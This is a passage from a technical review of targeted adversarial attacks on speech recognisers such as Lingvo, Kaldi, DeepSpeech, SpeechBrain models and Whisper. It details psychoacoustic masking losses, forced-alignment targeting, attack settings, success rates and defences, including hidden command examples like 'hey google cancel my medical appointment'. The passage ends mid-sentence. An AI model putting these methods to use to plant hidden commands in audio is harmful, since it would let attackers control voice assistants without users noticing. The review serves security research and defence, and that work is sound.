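To find out how much noise a recording can hide, Qin and colleagues cut it into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and compute the energy at each frequency. They then pick out the maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that a person could hear in silence and that are the strongest within half a Bark, a unit of frequency fitted to human hearing. Each masker raises the hearing threshold at nearby frequencies, more so above its own frequency than below. On a scale that puts the loudest frequency at 96 dB, an 80 dB masker at about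 1,250 Hz, or 10 Bark, hides sounds of up to about 71 dB at its own frequency, 59 dB one Bark higher and 44 dB one Bark lower, by the paper's formulas. Qin and colleagues add the contributions of all the maskers to the threshold in silence to get a limit for each frequency in each window. The limit is conservative because they treat every masker as a pure tone, which hides less than a noisy sound does.

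The second stage then minimises

cross-entropy on the target + α × masking loss

where the masking loss is the average, over all frequencies, of max(level of the added sound − masking threshold, 0). As with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, whatever already meets the condition, here a frequency with its noise below the threshold, adds nothing. The weight α starts at 0.05. Every 20 steps the attack checks the transcript and, if it is right, multiplies α by 1.2 to hide the noise better. Every 50 steps it makes the opposite check and multiplies α by 0.8 if the transcript is wrong. This goes on for 4,000 steps.

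This stage does not limit the perturbation's peak, so it may end up louder than it started, provided the speech masks it. Qin and colleagues needed the first stage because they found it hard to minimise the masking loss from the start with no limit on loudness. A perturbation that is already small is much easier to push under the masking threshold.

### A thousand sentences

The recordings came from LibriSpeech's clean test set, and the targets were transcripts of other recordings in that set. One attack made the model transcribe a sentence about a woman "engaged in her proper duties" as one beginning "old will is a fine fellow". All 1,000 attacks succeeded, with a target WER of 0%. By comparison, the model made at least one error on two in five of the original recordings.

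The figures count transcripts the model produced without the supplied text, so the mismatch between that text and the model's own output did not cause any attack to fail. It may have made the added sound louder in some attacks. While even one symbol in the transcript is wrong, the first stage cannot lower its limit and the second cannot give more weight to masking. Qin and colleagues do not report the final loudness of the added sound, so their results do not show whether this happened.

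Later attacks on other attention models have rarely failed. For *DistriBlock*, a study of how to detect altered recordings, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) ran a two-stage masking attack of this kind on 100 short recordings per model. Against an English recogniser with an LSTM decoder, 98 attacks produced the exact target, and the target WER was 1.09%. If the two failures were of average length, about half of their words were wrong. Those transcripts could have diverged from the target after an early mistake, or the attack might never have brought them close to it. All the attacks succeeded against two transformers, a newer type of network that also uses attention in the encoder.

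Qin and colleagues probably made the attack easier by using audiobook sentences as targets, because the decoder had been trained on audiobooks and had learned which words tend to follow which in them. *WaveGuard* (2021), another study of detection, repeated the attack on the same model with 100 Common Voice recordings and four short target phrases less like audiobook text, among them "browse to evil dot com" and "hey google cancel my medical appointment". The success rate was again 100%, so the attack does not depend on literary targets, at least when they are short.

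The targets were also about as long as the original sentences, because Qin and colleagues considered it unrealistic to turn a clip of ten words into one of twenty. Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, adapted the masking attack to DeepSpeech, a CTC model, which shows that masking does not depend on attention. They also found that longer targets succeeded slightly less often. With English targets within 10% of the original length, all 40 attacks succeeded. With targets 50% longer, the rate was 97.5% after the first stage and 95% after the second. Long targets would have been a revealing test for Lingvo, because an attention model isn't limited to one symbol per frame but does have to keep following the target text for longer.

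### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online to judge 100 of the recordings through headphones, and discarded the answers of three who failed control questions. For comparison, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same recordings with the same targets, and it succeeded every time.

When people heard one recording at a time, they reported noise in 23% of the masked examples, 19% of the clean recordings and 66% of the examples from the older attack. The difference between the masked and clean recordings was not statistically significant. The masked examples were easier to tell apart from the originals when listeners heard both. Listeners picked the clean version as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They judged a masked example identical to its original 76% of the time, compared with 85% when the two recordings really were identical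 and 24% for the older attack. The word "imperceptible" in the paper's title is therefore fair when someone hears only the altered recording, but slightly too strong when they can compare it with the original.

Qin and colleagues optimised adversarial examples over many simulated rooms with echoes. In such rooms, the recogniser transcribed these examples as the exact target phrase about 63 to 65% of the time, or 50% when masking was added. It never did so for examples made without the simulated rooms, whether by the older attack or with masking.

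The masked examples are fragile even without echoes. In one example from *WaveGuard*, storing each audio sample with 6 bits changed the transcript from "hey google" back to what the speaker actually said, "this is no place for you".

### Lingvo beside Kaldi and DeepSpeech

Masking attacks on Kaldi, a hybrid recogniser, and Lingvo, an attention-based one, appeared within about a year of each other. Qin and colleagues state that the differences between the two systems prevent a direct comparison of the results, so the results can't establish which type is harder to attack. They invite readers to listen to examples from both papers instead.

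Distortion on Lingvo can't be compared with distortion on DeepSpeech, mainly because no measured level is available for Lingvo. The starting limit of 2,000 is only an upper bound, and the second stage removes it. The masked examples would be hard to compare anyway, because the attack no longer tries to reduce their peak level. Carlini and Wagner's attack on Lingvo would be the natural comparison with their −31 dB on DeepSpeech, but Qin and colleagues report only how listeners judged it, not its level in decibels. Even with that figure, the recordings and target lengths would differ. A targeted attack succeeded every time despite the attention decoder, but whether Lingvo needed more or less distortion than DeepSpeech remains unknown.

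## Kaldi: attacking a hybrid recogniser

Most published attacks on hybrid recognisers target systems built with Kaldi. It was among the most popular speech recognition toolkits in research when Schönherr and colleagues attacked it in 2018. They also partly reverse-engineered the Amazon Echo's firmware and found signs that the device used Kaldi too.

A hybrid seems harder to attack than DeepSpeech or Lingvo because no useful gradient passes through the graph search that turns its state scores into words. Most small changes to the scores leave the transcript unchanged, and the rest switch it abruptly to a different text. The attacks on DeepSpeech and Lingvo could start from a loss on the target sentence, but the loss for Kaldi's network is computed against a sequence of states, which the sentence alone does not determine.

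### Aiming at states instead of words

An attacker who knows the graph can work backwards from the target sentence. The dictionary gives the sounds in each word, and the HMM divides each sound into states. In the graph, any sequence that passes through those states in the right order produces the target sentence. The attacker picks one such sequence, with one state for each frame, and alters the audio until the network scores those states highly. The ordinary search then finds that sequence. The attacker only has to compute the gradient from the network's output back through the differentiable front end to the waveform.

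The target can contain only words in the dictionary, but this restricts the attacker little because the dictionary is large. Schönherr and colleagues used Kaldi's standard recipe for the Wall Street Journal corpus, which has more than 80 hours of newspaper sentences read aloud. The dictionary had over 100,000 words. In one of their examples, Kaldi transcribed a sentence about the cost of a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you".

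The harder choice is which sequence to aim for, because many of them read as the same sentence. Suppose a recording has four frames, the target is "no", and each of its two sounds has a single state. (Real systems use several states per sound and many more frames.) Before the attack, the network gives these invented probabilities:

| State | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
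| n | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| o | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Three sequences decode to "no". The sequence n-o-o-o has a cross-entropy of 7.8, n-n-o-o has 9.4 and n-n-n-o has 11.7. Dividing the frames equally between the two states gives n-n-o-o, which requires the attacker to create an n in frame 2, where the vowel already scores five times as high. Targeting n-o-o-o avoids this and produces the same transcript.

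Forced alignment finds the best-fitting sequence automatically. Developers normally use it in training, giving it the words actually spoken in a recording. Schönherr and colleagues instead give Kaldi's aligner the attacker's sentence. They run it once, before the first gradient step, and keep the result as the target throughout.

The attack on Kaldi fixes one alignment at the start, unlike an attack with the CTC loss. Carlini and Wagner's quieter attack on DeepSpeech also fixed an alignment, but they took it from a recording that already produced the target. Forced alignment on the original recording is more of a guess, because the alignment that fits best before the attack may not be the easiest one to reach with a quiet sound.

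### What forced alignment is worth

Schönherr and colleagues also used hearing thresholds from the psychoacoustic model behind MP3 compression to hide the added sound under the original recording, as Qin and colleagues later did on Lingvo. At every step, the attack calculates how far the added sound is below the threshold plus a chosen tolerance at each frequency. It scales the gradient by this margin, so the gradient is zero where no margin is left. A tolerance of 20 dB therefore lets the added sound rise about 20 dB above the computed threshold before the gradient at that frequency reaches zero.

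To measure what each part of the attack contributes, they ran three versions on 70 Wall Street Journal recordings by ten speakers, with 500 steps each:

| Choice of states | Hearing limit | Target WER | Average excess over the hearing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames divided equally | None | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| Frames divided equally | 20 dB tolerance | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| Forced alignment | 20 dB tolerance | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

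With no limit on the added noise, the attack almost always got past the graph search, even with the crudest possible timing. The hearing limit made the attack much weaker, but forced alignment recovered nearly half of that loss and made the noise less audible.

Forced alignment made little difference when there was no hearing limit on the added sound. The target WER was 2.14%, about the same as with equal division. Without a limit, an attacker can create any sound in any frame, but has to use what the recording already contains when the limit is tight.

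The tolerance also has a large effect. With forced alignment and 500 steps, the target WER was 11.07% at a tolerance of 40 dB and 92.69% at 10 dB. At zero tolerance it reached 138.21%, probably because words from the original sentence counted as insertions. All the recordings in these tests had the same target text, so a different target could have given different figures.

### The conditions behind the 98%

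The abstract of the 2018 paper reports a success rate of up to 98% and a computing time of under two minutes for a ten-second recording, but the two figures come from different conditions.

To measure the success rate, Schönherr and colleagues ran 100 attacks, each pairing a randomly chosen speech recording with a target from a list of 120 texts. They checked the transcript every 100 steps, stopped at the first exact match, and gave up after 5,000 steps. At a tolerance of 40 dB, two of the 100 attacks failed. They limited targets to six speech sounds per second of audio because an earlier test had shown that errors rose clearly as this rate increased. In that test, about four sounds per second gave the fewest errors.

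The two minutes cover 500 steps on a six-core desktop processor. At that speed, an attack that ran all 5,000 steps would take up to about 20 minutes. Most attacks needed fewer, and Schönherr and colleagues advise against going beyond 500 because each step can add noise.

At zero tolerance, the same experiment seems to contradict the tests with a fixed number of steps, which suggested that Kaldi withstands well-hidden attacks. The average target WER in those tests was 138% after 500 steps and 129% after 1,000, but here at most nine attacks in 100 failed, with either speech or music. The targets were different, some attacks ran for longer, and each one stopped as soon as it succeeded, which may be enough to explain the gap.

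The successful examples had an average SNR of 15.9 dB with no hearing limit and 21.8 dB with a tolerance of 20 dB. In a listening test, 22 people transcribed the original recordings with a word error rate of 12.59% and the altered ones with 12.61%, and none of them made out the hidden sentence. A second group compared the versions through headphones and usually rated the original higher, so the noise was often audible even though it did not make the speech harder to understand.

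### States copied from a spoken command

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, took their target states from a spoken recording of the command, usually made with a speech synthesiser. They ran Kaldi on the recording and noted the identifier of the most likely state in each frame, then altered a song until its most likely states matched that list frame by frame. Slow speech repeats the same state for many frames, so they cut some of the repeats, which left less of the song to change. Kaldi is certain to decode the list as the command, because it has just done so, but the list ignores the song, whereas forced alignment looks for states that fit the recording being altered. When they fed the songs directly into Kaldi, it recognised every word of all 12 commands, at an energy SNR of 14 to 18.6 dB.

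### Are hybrids more robust?

Some comparisons suggest that hybrids are harder to attack. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (2018) describes an attack that evolves the added sound without using gradients. The resulting transcripts were on average 1.0 word away from the target on DeepSpeech and 1.83 on Kaldi. But Kaldi also made twice as many errors as DeepSpeech on the unaltered recordings. The white-box attacks on Kaldi worked because they could aim at chosen states, which a search without gradients cannot do. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how Kaldi fares against an attacker who knows its weights.

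Even a white-box attack can give a weak result if its target sequence is poor. In the three-version test, the target WER ranged from 36.43% to 64.29% with the same network, graph and tolerance. Testing only equal division would have made Kaldi look much more robust than it is. Forced alignment may not be the best choice either, so 36.43% may also overstate Kaldi's robustness.

The step size can distort measured success rates in the same way. *Dompteur*, a paper by members of the same group that tests a defence that removes inaudible sound, repeated the 2018 attack on unmodified Kaldi. The test used 50 recordings of about five seconds, the target "send secret financial report", and up to 2,000 steps. Without hearing limits, the attack produced the exact target for all 50 recordings at three of the four step sizes, and for 49 at the other. With hearing limits, it succeeded on 17, 28, 23 and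 16 recordings at the four step sizes. In total, 37 recordings, or 74%, succeeded with at least one step size. An attacker with enough time would try all four, so 74% is a better estimate of Kaldi's weakness here than any of the separate rates, which run from 32% to 56%.

The discrepancy was even larger for music. In 2018, the attack with hearing limits succeeded on at least 91 of 100 music clips. In the repeat, it succeeded on only 3 of 50, even with the best step size for each clip. Both experiments used Kaldi's Wall Street Journal recipe, so the difference most likely comes from the clips, targets and attack settings.

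There is some evidence that the graph search resists weak attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) combined forced alignment with gradient descent to attack a small hybrid that recognises only strings of digits. Some versions of the recogniser averaged the output of several networks. When the attacker's gradient was also averaged over several networks, the attack became weaker and the recogniser was more likely to return the original digits. They attribute this to the search, which favours sequences of states that stay consistent over time. If an attack changes the predicted state in only scattered frames, the search can still recover the original words from the surrounding frames.

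This effect is plausible, but Däubener and colleagues did not isolate it by running the same network with a different search. It also affects only attacks that leave some frames unchanged. The averaged networks they tested were harder to attack than an ordinary one. Accuracy on the attacker's digits was 40 to 70% for the averaged networks and almost 50 percentage points higher for the ordinary network. But the attack on the averaged networks took its gradient from a single network, so a poor gradient may explain some of the difference.

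Playing the examples through a loudspeaker makes the attack much harder. For IMPERIO, Schönherr and colleagues optimised their examples over many simulated rooms, then played them to Kaldi in a real room. At best, 5 of 20 recordings produced the exact target in at least one of five playings. With hearing limits applied, the best result was 2 of 20. Modelling longer echoes reduced the average target WER from 42.2% to 33.3%, but also reduced exact successes from five to two.

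### A hybrid with a differentiable graph

Newer software has removed much of the original obstacle. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) attacked a hybrid built with K2, a toolkit that can calculate derivatives through graphs, in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition*. The network was a Conformer, which combines attention with convolution, and the loss was lattice-free MMI (maximum mutual information). This loss compares the total score of the state sequences that fit the target text with the total score of all sequences the training graph allows. Like the CTC loss, it covers many alignments at once, so the attacker does not have to choose one.

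Joshi and colleagues attacked the first 100 recordings in LibriSpeech's clean test set, using targets about as long as the original sentences. After seven steps, the target WER was still above 90% at every noise level they tried. After 500 steps, it was 40.71% when no sample of the added noise could exceed 0.01, and 16.47% when the limit was 0.1, a level they call very perceptible. These limits don't account for how loud each recording is, so the results can't be compared with the −31 dB for DeepSpeech.

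As with Kaldi, the target WER of 40.71% seems to partly measure how well the attack ran, not just how robust the recogniser is. When they added faint random noise to the recogniser's input, a common defence, the target WER fell to 16.37%, meaning the attack became far more successful. That would be hard to explain if the recogniser had been resistant to the attack, but it fits an attack that had settled on a poor solution. Random noise can move an optimiser away from such a solution, and the steps here were coarse, each changing every sample by a fifth of the limit. At the louder limit, the same noise made almost no difference.

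Joshi and colleagues also trained the system to resist attacks. They put a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the added sound, in front of the recogniser, and fine-tuned one or both on fresh adversarial examples. All the defended versions below also used the random noise:

| System | Target WER, limit 0.01 | Target WER, limit 0.1 | Ordinary WER without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40.71% | 16.47% | 4.53% |
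| Recogniser fine-tuned, no denoiser | 91.07% | 10.03% | 4.97% |
| Recogniser and denoiser both fine-tuned | 97.94% | 48.92% | 5.17% |
| Only the denoiser fine-tuned | 100.05% | 93.23% | 5.70% |

Fine-tuning only the recogniser blocked most attacks at the quieter limit but made the system slightly easier to control at the louder one, perhaps because the training examples only went up to a limit of 0.02. At both limits, fine-tuning only the denoiser worked best at stopping attackers from forcing a chosen sentence, though it added about one error per hundred words on clean speech. Even with this defence, the recogniser got 82.84% of the speaker's words wrong under the louder attack.

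The attacker in these tests knew about the denoiser and computed gradients through it, so the results are stronger than those for a defence that relies on secrecy. But the attack used the same 500 steps and coarse step size that had fallen short on the undefended system, so a better-tuned attack might also do more damage to the defended systems.

### Hybrids in use today

There seem to be no white-box attacks on hybrids from 2025 or 2026. Recent white-box attacks, such as Protopopov's on Wav2Vec2, target end-to-end models. Speech recognition research has also shifted towards these models. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) calls end-to-end designs dominant and hybrids traditional.

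Hybrid recognisers are still in use. *Federated Heterogeneous Language Model Optimization for Hybrid Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes them as widely adopted in industry through toolkits such as Kaldi, because developers can adapt the network and the language model separately. In 2023 the Japanese company Advanced Media wrote in *Differences and features between hybrid speech recognition and End-to-End speech recognition* that its products still relied mainly on hybrids, which it found easier to adjust for individual customers. Because hybrids need only modest amounts of data, they may also help with endangered languages, the subject of *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (2025), although Kaldi takes considerable expertise to use. None of these sources gives the number of hybrid systems in use.

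Hybrids are easy to adapt, which may also help an attacker. If a supplier gives several customers the same network with different dictionaries and language models, a recording that makes the network predict the right states could in principle work on all of them. It would fail if a customer's dictionary lacked the target words, or if their language model favoured another sentence strongly enough to outweigh the network's scores.

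## CTC and attention models attacked with the same methods

The separate attacks on DeepSpeech, Lingvo and Kaldi can't be used to rank the three designs by how hard they are to attack. It is fairer to run the same attack on a CTC model and an attention model, using the same recordings. A handful of studies have done this, computing a separate perturbation for each recording. In all of them, targeted attacks worked at least partly on both designs. When the two designs shared an encoder or had encoders of the same type, the CTC version was easier to attack. Changing the type of encoder often made a larger difference than swapping CTC for attention.

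### DeepSpeech 2 and Espresso

Żelasko and colleagues compared DeepSpeech 2, a CTC model with convolutional and recurrent layers, to a Transformer attention model built in the Espresso toolkit for encoder-decoder recognisers. They trained both on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech and attacked the first 100 recordings in its clean test set. Without an attack, DeepSpeech 2 had a word error rate of 10.9% and the Transformer 4.4%.

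They ran two weak attacks and a strong one. The weakest, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step that moves every audio sample by the full amount allowed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps within the same limit. Here it took seven, each a fifth of the limit. Both attacks aimed at random sentences from LibriSpeech but almost never produced them, so Żelasko and colleagues measured only how badly they damaged the correct transcript. In this table a higher figure means a more damaging attack:

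| Limit on each sample | DeepSpeech 2, one step | DeepSpeech 2, seven steps | Espresso, one step | Espresso, seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 14.5% | 15.2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.001 | 34.6% | 46.4% | 10.2% | 7.9% |
| 0.01 | 77.9% | 97.5% | 65.3% | 22.6% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 111.5% | 108.0% | 97.3% |

At a limit of 0.01, the seven-step attack made DeepSpeech 2's transcripts unusable, while Espresso made fewer than one error per four words. Based on that result alone, Espresso, the attention model, looks far more robust.

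The one-step results cast doubt on this. Seven steps should do at least as much damage as one, because the attack can move just as far and recomputes the gradient along the way. They did on DeepSpeech 2, but on Espresso they did much less damage than one step at a limit of 0.01. A single full-sized step adds more noise energy, but that explains little of the gap, since random noise of the same energy raised Espresso's word error rate only to 11.9%.

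The likely explanation is gradient masking, in which recordings that would fool a model exist, but its gradients don't lead the attack to them, so the model looks robust. Noise computed from Espresso's own gradients was no more effective than noise computed on DeepSpeech 2, which also suggests masking. At a limit of 0.001, seven-step noise computed on DeepSpeech 2 gave Espresso a word error rate of 8.0%, and noise computed from Espresso's own gradients gave 7.9%.

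Żelasko and colleagues suspected that Espresso's apparent robustness to PGD came from label smoothing, a standard part of its training recipe. Ordinary training pushes the network to give the correct symbol a probability of 1. Label smoothing sets the target slightly lower and spreads the rest over the other symbols. They retrained Espresso without label smoothing and repeated the attacks at a limit of 0.01. The word error rate rose from 22.6% to 58.6% under the seven-step PGD attack and fell from 65.3% to 22.2% under the one-step attack, while accuracy on clean speech barely changed. Much of the apparent robustness to PGD therefore came from label smoothing rather than the attention decoder. Even without label smoothing, Espresso had a lower error rate under PGD than DeepSpeech 2, which reached 97.5%, but the two systems also differ in their encoders and in how well they recognise clean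 speech.

The strong attack was the two-stage masking attack that Qin and colleagues had used on Lingvo. It eliminated the attention model's advantage, reducing the target WER to 5.1% on DeepSpeech 2, and on Espresso to 4.0% with label smoothing and 5.8% without it.

These figures show that both systems are vulnerable, but not that they are equally so, because Żelasko and colleagues tuned the attack separately for each system to get a low target WER. The limit on the added noise started at 0.01 for DeepSpeech 2 and at 0.75 for Espresso, which is 75 times, or 37.5 dB, higher. If samples run from −1 to 1, as is usual, a limit of 0.75 hardly restricts the noise. The attack can lower the limit as it runs, but the paper does not give the final loudness of the noise for either system.

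Attacking Espresso, the attention model, may have required a louder sound, but the evidence is indirect and the size of the difference is unknown. When Żelasko and colleagues gave DeepSpeech 2 the examples made for Espresso, it got 81.2% of the speaker's words wrong, whereas Espresso's error rate on the examples made for DeepSpeech 2 was only 17.9%. They suggest that the high magnitude of the Espresso examples could explain DeepSpeech 2's high error rate.

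### One encoder with two kinds of output

Raphael Olivier and Bhiksha Raj removed most of these differences in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*. They took two attention models from SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit, one built from LSTMs and one from Transformers. SpeechBrain had trained each with a CTC loss on the encoder as well as the usual cross-entropy on the decoder's output. They could therefore use each network whole, as an attention model, or without its decoder, as a CTC model with the same encoder weights. They added three versions of wav2vec 2.0, a CTC model whose encoder first learns from speech without transcripts.

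They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 LibriSpeech recordings for up to 5,000 steps, with no external language model. For each recording they chose whichever of three target sentences was closest in length to the original. The table gives the energy SNR, so a higher number means a quieter perturbation:

| Model | Success rate | Target WER | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention | 66% | 17.0% | 14 dB |
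| LSTM, CTC | 91% | 4.6% | 23 dB |
| Transformer, attention | 100% | 0% | 37 dB |
| Transformer, CTC | 100% | 0% | 40 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, base, 100 hours of transcribed speech | 100% | 0% | 35 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, base, 960 hours | 100% | 0% | 35 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, large, 960 hours | 100% | 0% | 32 dB |

Olivier and Raj conclude that attention models are harder to attack than CTC models, and both pairs of models support this. On the LSTM network, the attack failed more often against the attention version and needed about eight times as much noise energy. On the Transformer, the attack always succeeded, but the attention version required about twice as much noise energy, a difference of 3 dB. That difference is small, since the SNRs also moved by up to 3 dB when they repeated the experiment with the masking attack.

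The type of network mattered much more. The SNR was 23 dB higher for the Transformer than for the LSTM in the attention versions and 17 dB higher in the CTC versions, so the noise had roughly 200 and 50 times less energy. The attention versions differ in both encoder and decoder, but the CTC versions have no decoder, so their 17 dB difference must come from the encoders and how SpeechBrain trained them. Knowing only that a recogniser uses CTC is little help in predicting how quiet an attack on it can be.

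The 66% success rate is probably not the limit for LSTM attention models, since Pizarro and colleagues later reached 98% on a similar one. Many of the failures were also near misses. The target WER was 17%, and all the errors came from the third of attacks that failed, so about half the words in those transcripts were wrong if they were of average length. The failed attacks on the CTC version also got about half the words wrong.

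Olivier and Raj suspect that gradient masking also explains why a decoder makes the attack harder, since the decoder adds layers and gradients tend to become less useful as a network gets deeper. They also ran PGD for 100 steps to cause errors of any kind, and the Transformer's attention version made fewer errors than its CTC version. But Carlini and Wagner's attack, which they consider especially good at getting around optimisation problems, succeeded every time on both versions, at 37 and 40 dB. If the decoder had given real protection, the stronger attack should have needed much more noise to succeed.

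Masking does not explain all of Olivier and Raj's results. PGD did less damage to the Transformers than to the LSTMs, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded more easily on the Transformers. Olivier and Raj have no ready explanation for this reversal. PGD was used to cause any errors and Carlini and Wagner's attack to produce a chosen sentence, so the Transformers may resist the first kind of attack better than the LSTMs do and the second kind worse.

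Their transfer tests suggest that the weakness lies in the encoder, and that damage to its vectors ruins the transcript whichever output stage follows. They computed PGD noise at 25 dB through the CTC layer of the LSTM network and fed the result to the attention version with the same encoder. Its word error rate reached 121%. When the encoders differed, the error rates were much lower. Noise from the LSTM's CTC version gave the Transformer attention model a rate of 34%, and noise from the Transformer's CTC version gave the LSTM attention model 14%.

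Targeted examples did not transfer in the same way. Those made for the LSTM's CTC version had a target WER of 85.8% on the attention version, even though the encoder was the same. To get a chosen sentence, the attacker needs encoder vectors that a particular output stage will turn into that sentence, and the CTC layer and the attention decoder process the vectors differently.

*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) concludes that noise designed to cause arbitrary errors does not transfer from CTC to encoder-decoder models. Noise made for one CTC model raised another's word error rate from 2% to as much as 19%, but had no useful effect on Whisper. However, the paper notes that Whisper also differs from the CTC models in its training data and front end. The LSTM pair shows that noise can transfer between the two designs when they share an encoder.

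### Models that combine CTC and attention

Some recognisers have both CTC and attention outputs and add their scores during decoding. This could make an attack harder, because it has to work on both outputs, or easier, because a high enough score from one may outweigh the other's.

Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, compared CTC and attention models using targeted attacks. They fine-tuned several versions of a public recogniser with a Conformer encoder on US and Indian English from Common Voice, using the CTC loss alone, the attention loss alone, or both. They ran PGD for up to 2,000 steps on about 1,000 recordings, with the same limit on the energy of the added sound for every version. For a five-second recording, that limit allows an average (root-mean-square) level of about 0.007 on a scale where the largest possible sample is 1.

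The table gives the target WER, so a lower figure means a more successful attack:

| Outputs used to produce the transcript | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC only | 37.5% | 15.2% | 7.1% |
| Both, CTC weight 0.3 | 59.9% | 35.2% | 19.2% |
| Both, CTC weight 0.5 | 61.6% | 37.5% | 20.4% |
| Both, CTC weight 0.7 | 76.6% | 53.9% | 37.0% |
| Attention only | 93.4% | 72.3% | 49.8% |
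| Attention only, after training with both losses | 97–100% | 79–82% | 60–63% |

The CTC version was by far the easiest to control. Using both outputs made the model easier to attack than using attention alone, even when CTC counted for only 30% of the score. Das and Chau suggest that this is because CTC models tend to be "peaky", putting nearly all the probability on one symbol in each frame. An attacker can exploit this to make the CTC layer assign an extremely high probability to the target.

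A CTC layer that assigns extreme probabilities can determine the output even when its weight is small. In an invented example, someone says "yes" and the attacker wants the recogniser to output "no". The CTC layer gives "no" a probability of 0.99 and "yes" one in a million, while the attention decoder gives "no" 0.01 and "yes" 0.90. If the search adds the natural logarithms of these probabilities, weighted 0.3 for CTC and 0.7 for attention, "no" scores −3.2 and "yes" scores −4.2, so the search returns "no".

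This doesn't explain why a CTC weight of 0.7 gave more protection than 0.3. Das and Chau take it as a sign that even a CTC layer with little training and a low weight can override the decoder. But each row comes from a separately fine-tuned network, so some of the differences may come from the training runs.

The gap between CTC and attention may also be smaller than the table suggests, because the attack on the attention version was still improving when it ended. Its target WER fell by almost eight points in the last 500 steps, so it would probably have done better with more time. The figures therefore partly measure how fast the attack works. It reached a lower target WER after 500 steps on the CTC version than after 2,000 on the attention version.

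The choice of targets may also have widened the gap. Das and Chau produced their targets with a generator of "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as filler text, to avoid words that occurred in the original sentences. An attention decoder trained on English should assign mock Latin a very low probability, which matters much less for a CTC model. The attention model therefore had an advantage that it might not have against an attacker who wanted an ordinary English command. Repeating the experiment with English targets would show how much of the gap depends on this.

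Das and Chau advise training with both losses but ignoring the CTC layer when producing transcripts. Doing so raised the target WER after 2,000 attack steps from 49.8% to between 60% and 63%. When they also trained the encoder to recognise the speaker's accent, the target WER reached 67.0%. The attack was still making progress at that point, so these changes may only slow it down.

An earlier study of combined models, *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, tried only to cause errors of any kind. Its attack took a single step and altered the features instead of the audio, so the results provide little evidence about forcing a chosen sentence. They do add to the evidence on shared encoders. Noise computed from the attention loss alone raised the word error rate on recorded talks from 22.8% to 89.1% when the search used only attention. Giving CTC half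 the weight in the search provided no protection, even though the attack had ignored the CTC layer, and the rate rose from 18.6% to 89.9%.

### A CTC model between two attention models

Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on three attention models and one CTC model, all from SpeechBrain. They made 300 adversarial examples for each model, using up to 3,000 steps per example. Two of the attention models have the same kind of recurrent encoder but split words into different numbers of pieces and come with different language models. The results below are for versions trained without added noise or speed changes. Peak-level distortion is given here with Carlini and Wagner's sign convention, which is the opposite of the paper's.

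| Model | Success rate | Average steps to first success | Peak-level distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, recurrent, 5,000 word pieces | 88.3% | 454 | −27.2 dB |
| CTC, wav2vec 2.0 | 100% | 155 | −35.4 dB |
| Attention, recurrent, 1,000 word pieces | 98.3% | 107 | −42.0 dB |
| Attention, Transformer | 100% | 19 | −56.3 dB |

The CTC model falls between the two recurrent attention models, which are almost 15 dB apart, so the design of the output does not predict which of these models is harder to attack. The Transformer, also an attention model, was the easiest. Attacks on it succeeded after 19 steps on average, with a sound that peaked at about 0.15% of the recording's peak.

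This does not contradict the results for shared encoders. The four networks differ in their encoders, and in two cases in their word pieces and language models, so these differences could easily hide a small advantage for attention. It also matches the large gap that Olivier and Raj found between Transformers and recurrent networks. That agreement is less surprising because Pizzi and colleagues used software that Olivier and Raj had written.

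Training can also change the result even when the design stays the same. When Pizzi and colleagues trained the wav2vec model on recordings played at slightly different speeds, its distortion went from −35.4 to −29.6 dB and the attack needed 343 steps instead of 155. When they also added background noise and echoes to the training, both figures returned almost exactly to their original values. The model's accuracy on clean speech hardly changed in either case. The 5.8 dB change from varying the speed is larger than the gap between the CTC and attention versions of Olivier and Raj's Transformer.

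### Attacks on Whisper

Whisper is a harder test for attacks than the other attention models because training on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio has made it unusually robust to ordinary noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, showed that it is still vulnerable to noise computed to mislead it. Perturbations at 35 to 45 dB SNR could badly damage its transcripts or make it output a sentence the attacker chose.

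Whisper also differs from the other attention models in its training data, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of its decoder. It does show that a large attention model trained on huge amounts of data can be vulnerable to targeted attacks.

Whisper's decoder also has a weakness that a plain CTC model lacks. Multilingual versions first identify the spoken language and then produce text to match. Olivier and Raj found that they could degrade the transcripts very easily by making Whisper identify the wrong language. The attacker has to change only that one prediction, because the decoder carries the mistake through the rest of the transcript. This method does not let the attacker choose the words of the transcript.

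### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run the same targeted attack on matched CTC and attention models. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It compares CTC models with transducers, which, like attention models, take earlier symbols into account.

Fang and colleagues mixed two synthetic voice commands, such as "open the door" and "play music", and tried to make the recogniser transcribe only one of them. They ran 500 steps on each of the 90 ordered pairs from a list of ten commands. The attack succeeded every time on all four recognisers, with these average energy SNRs:

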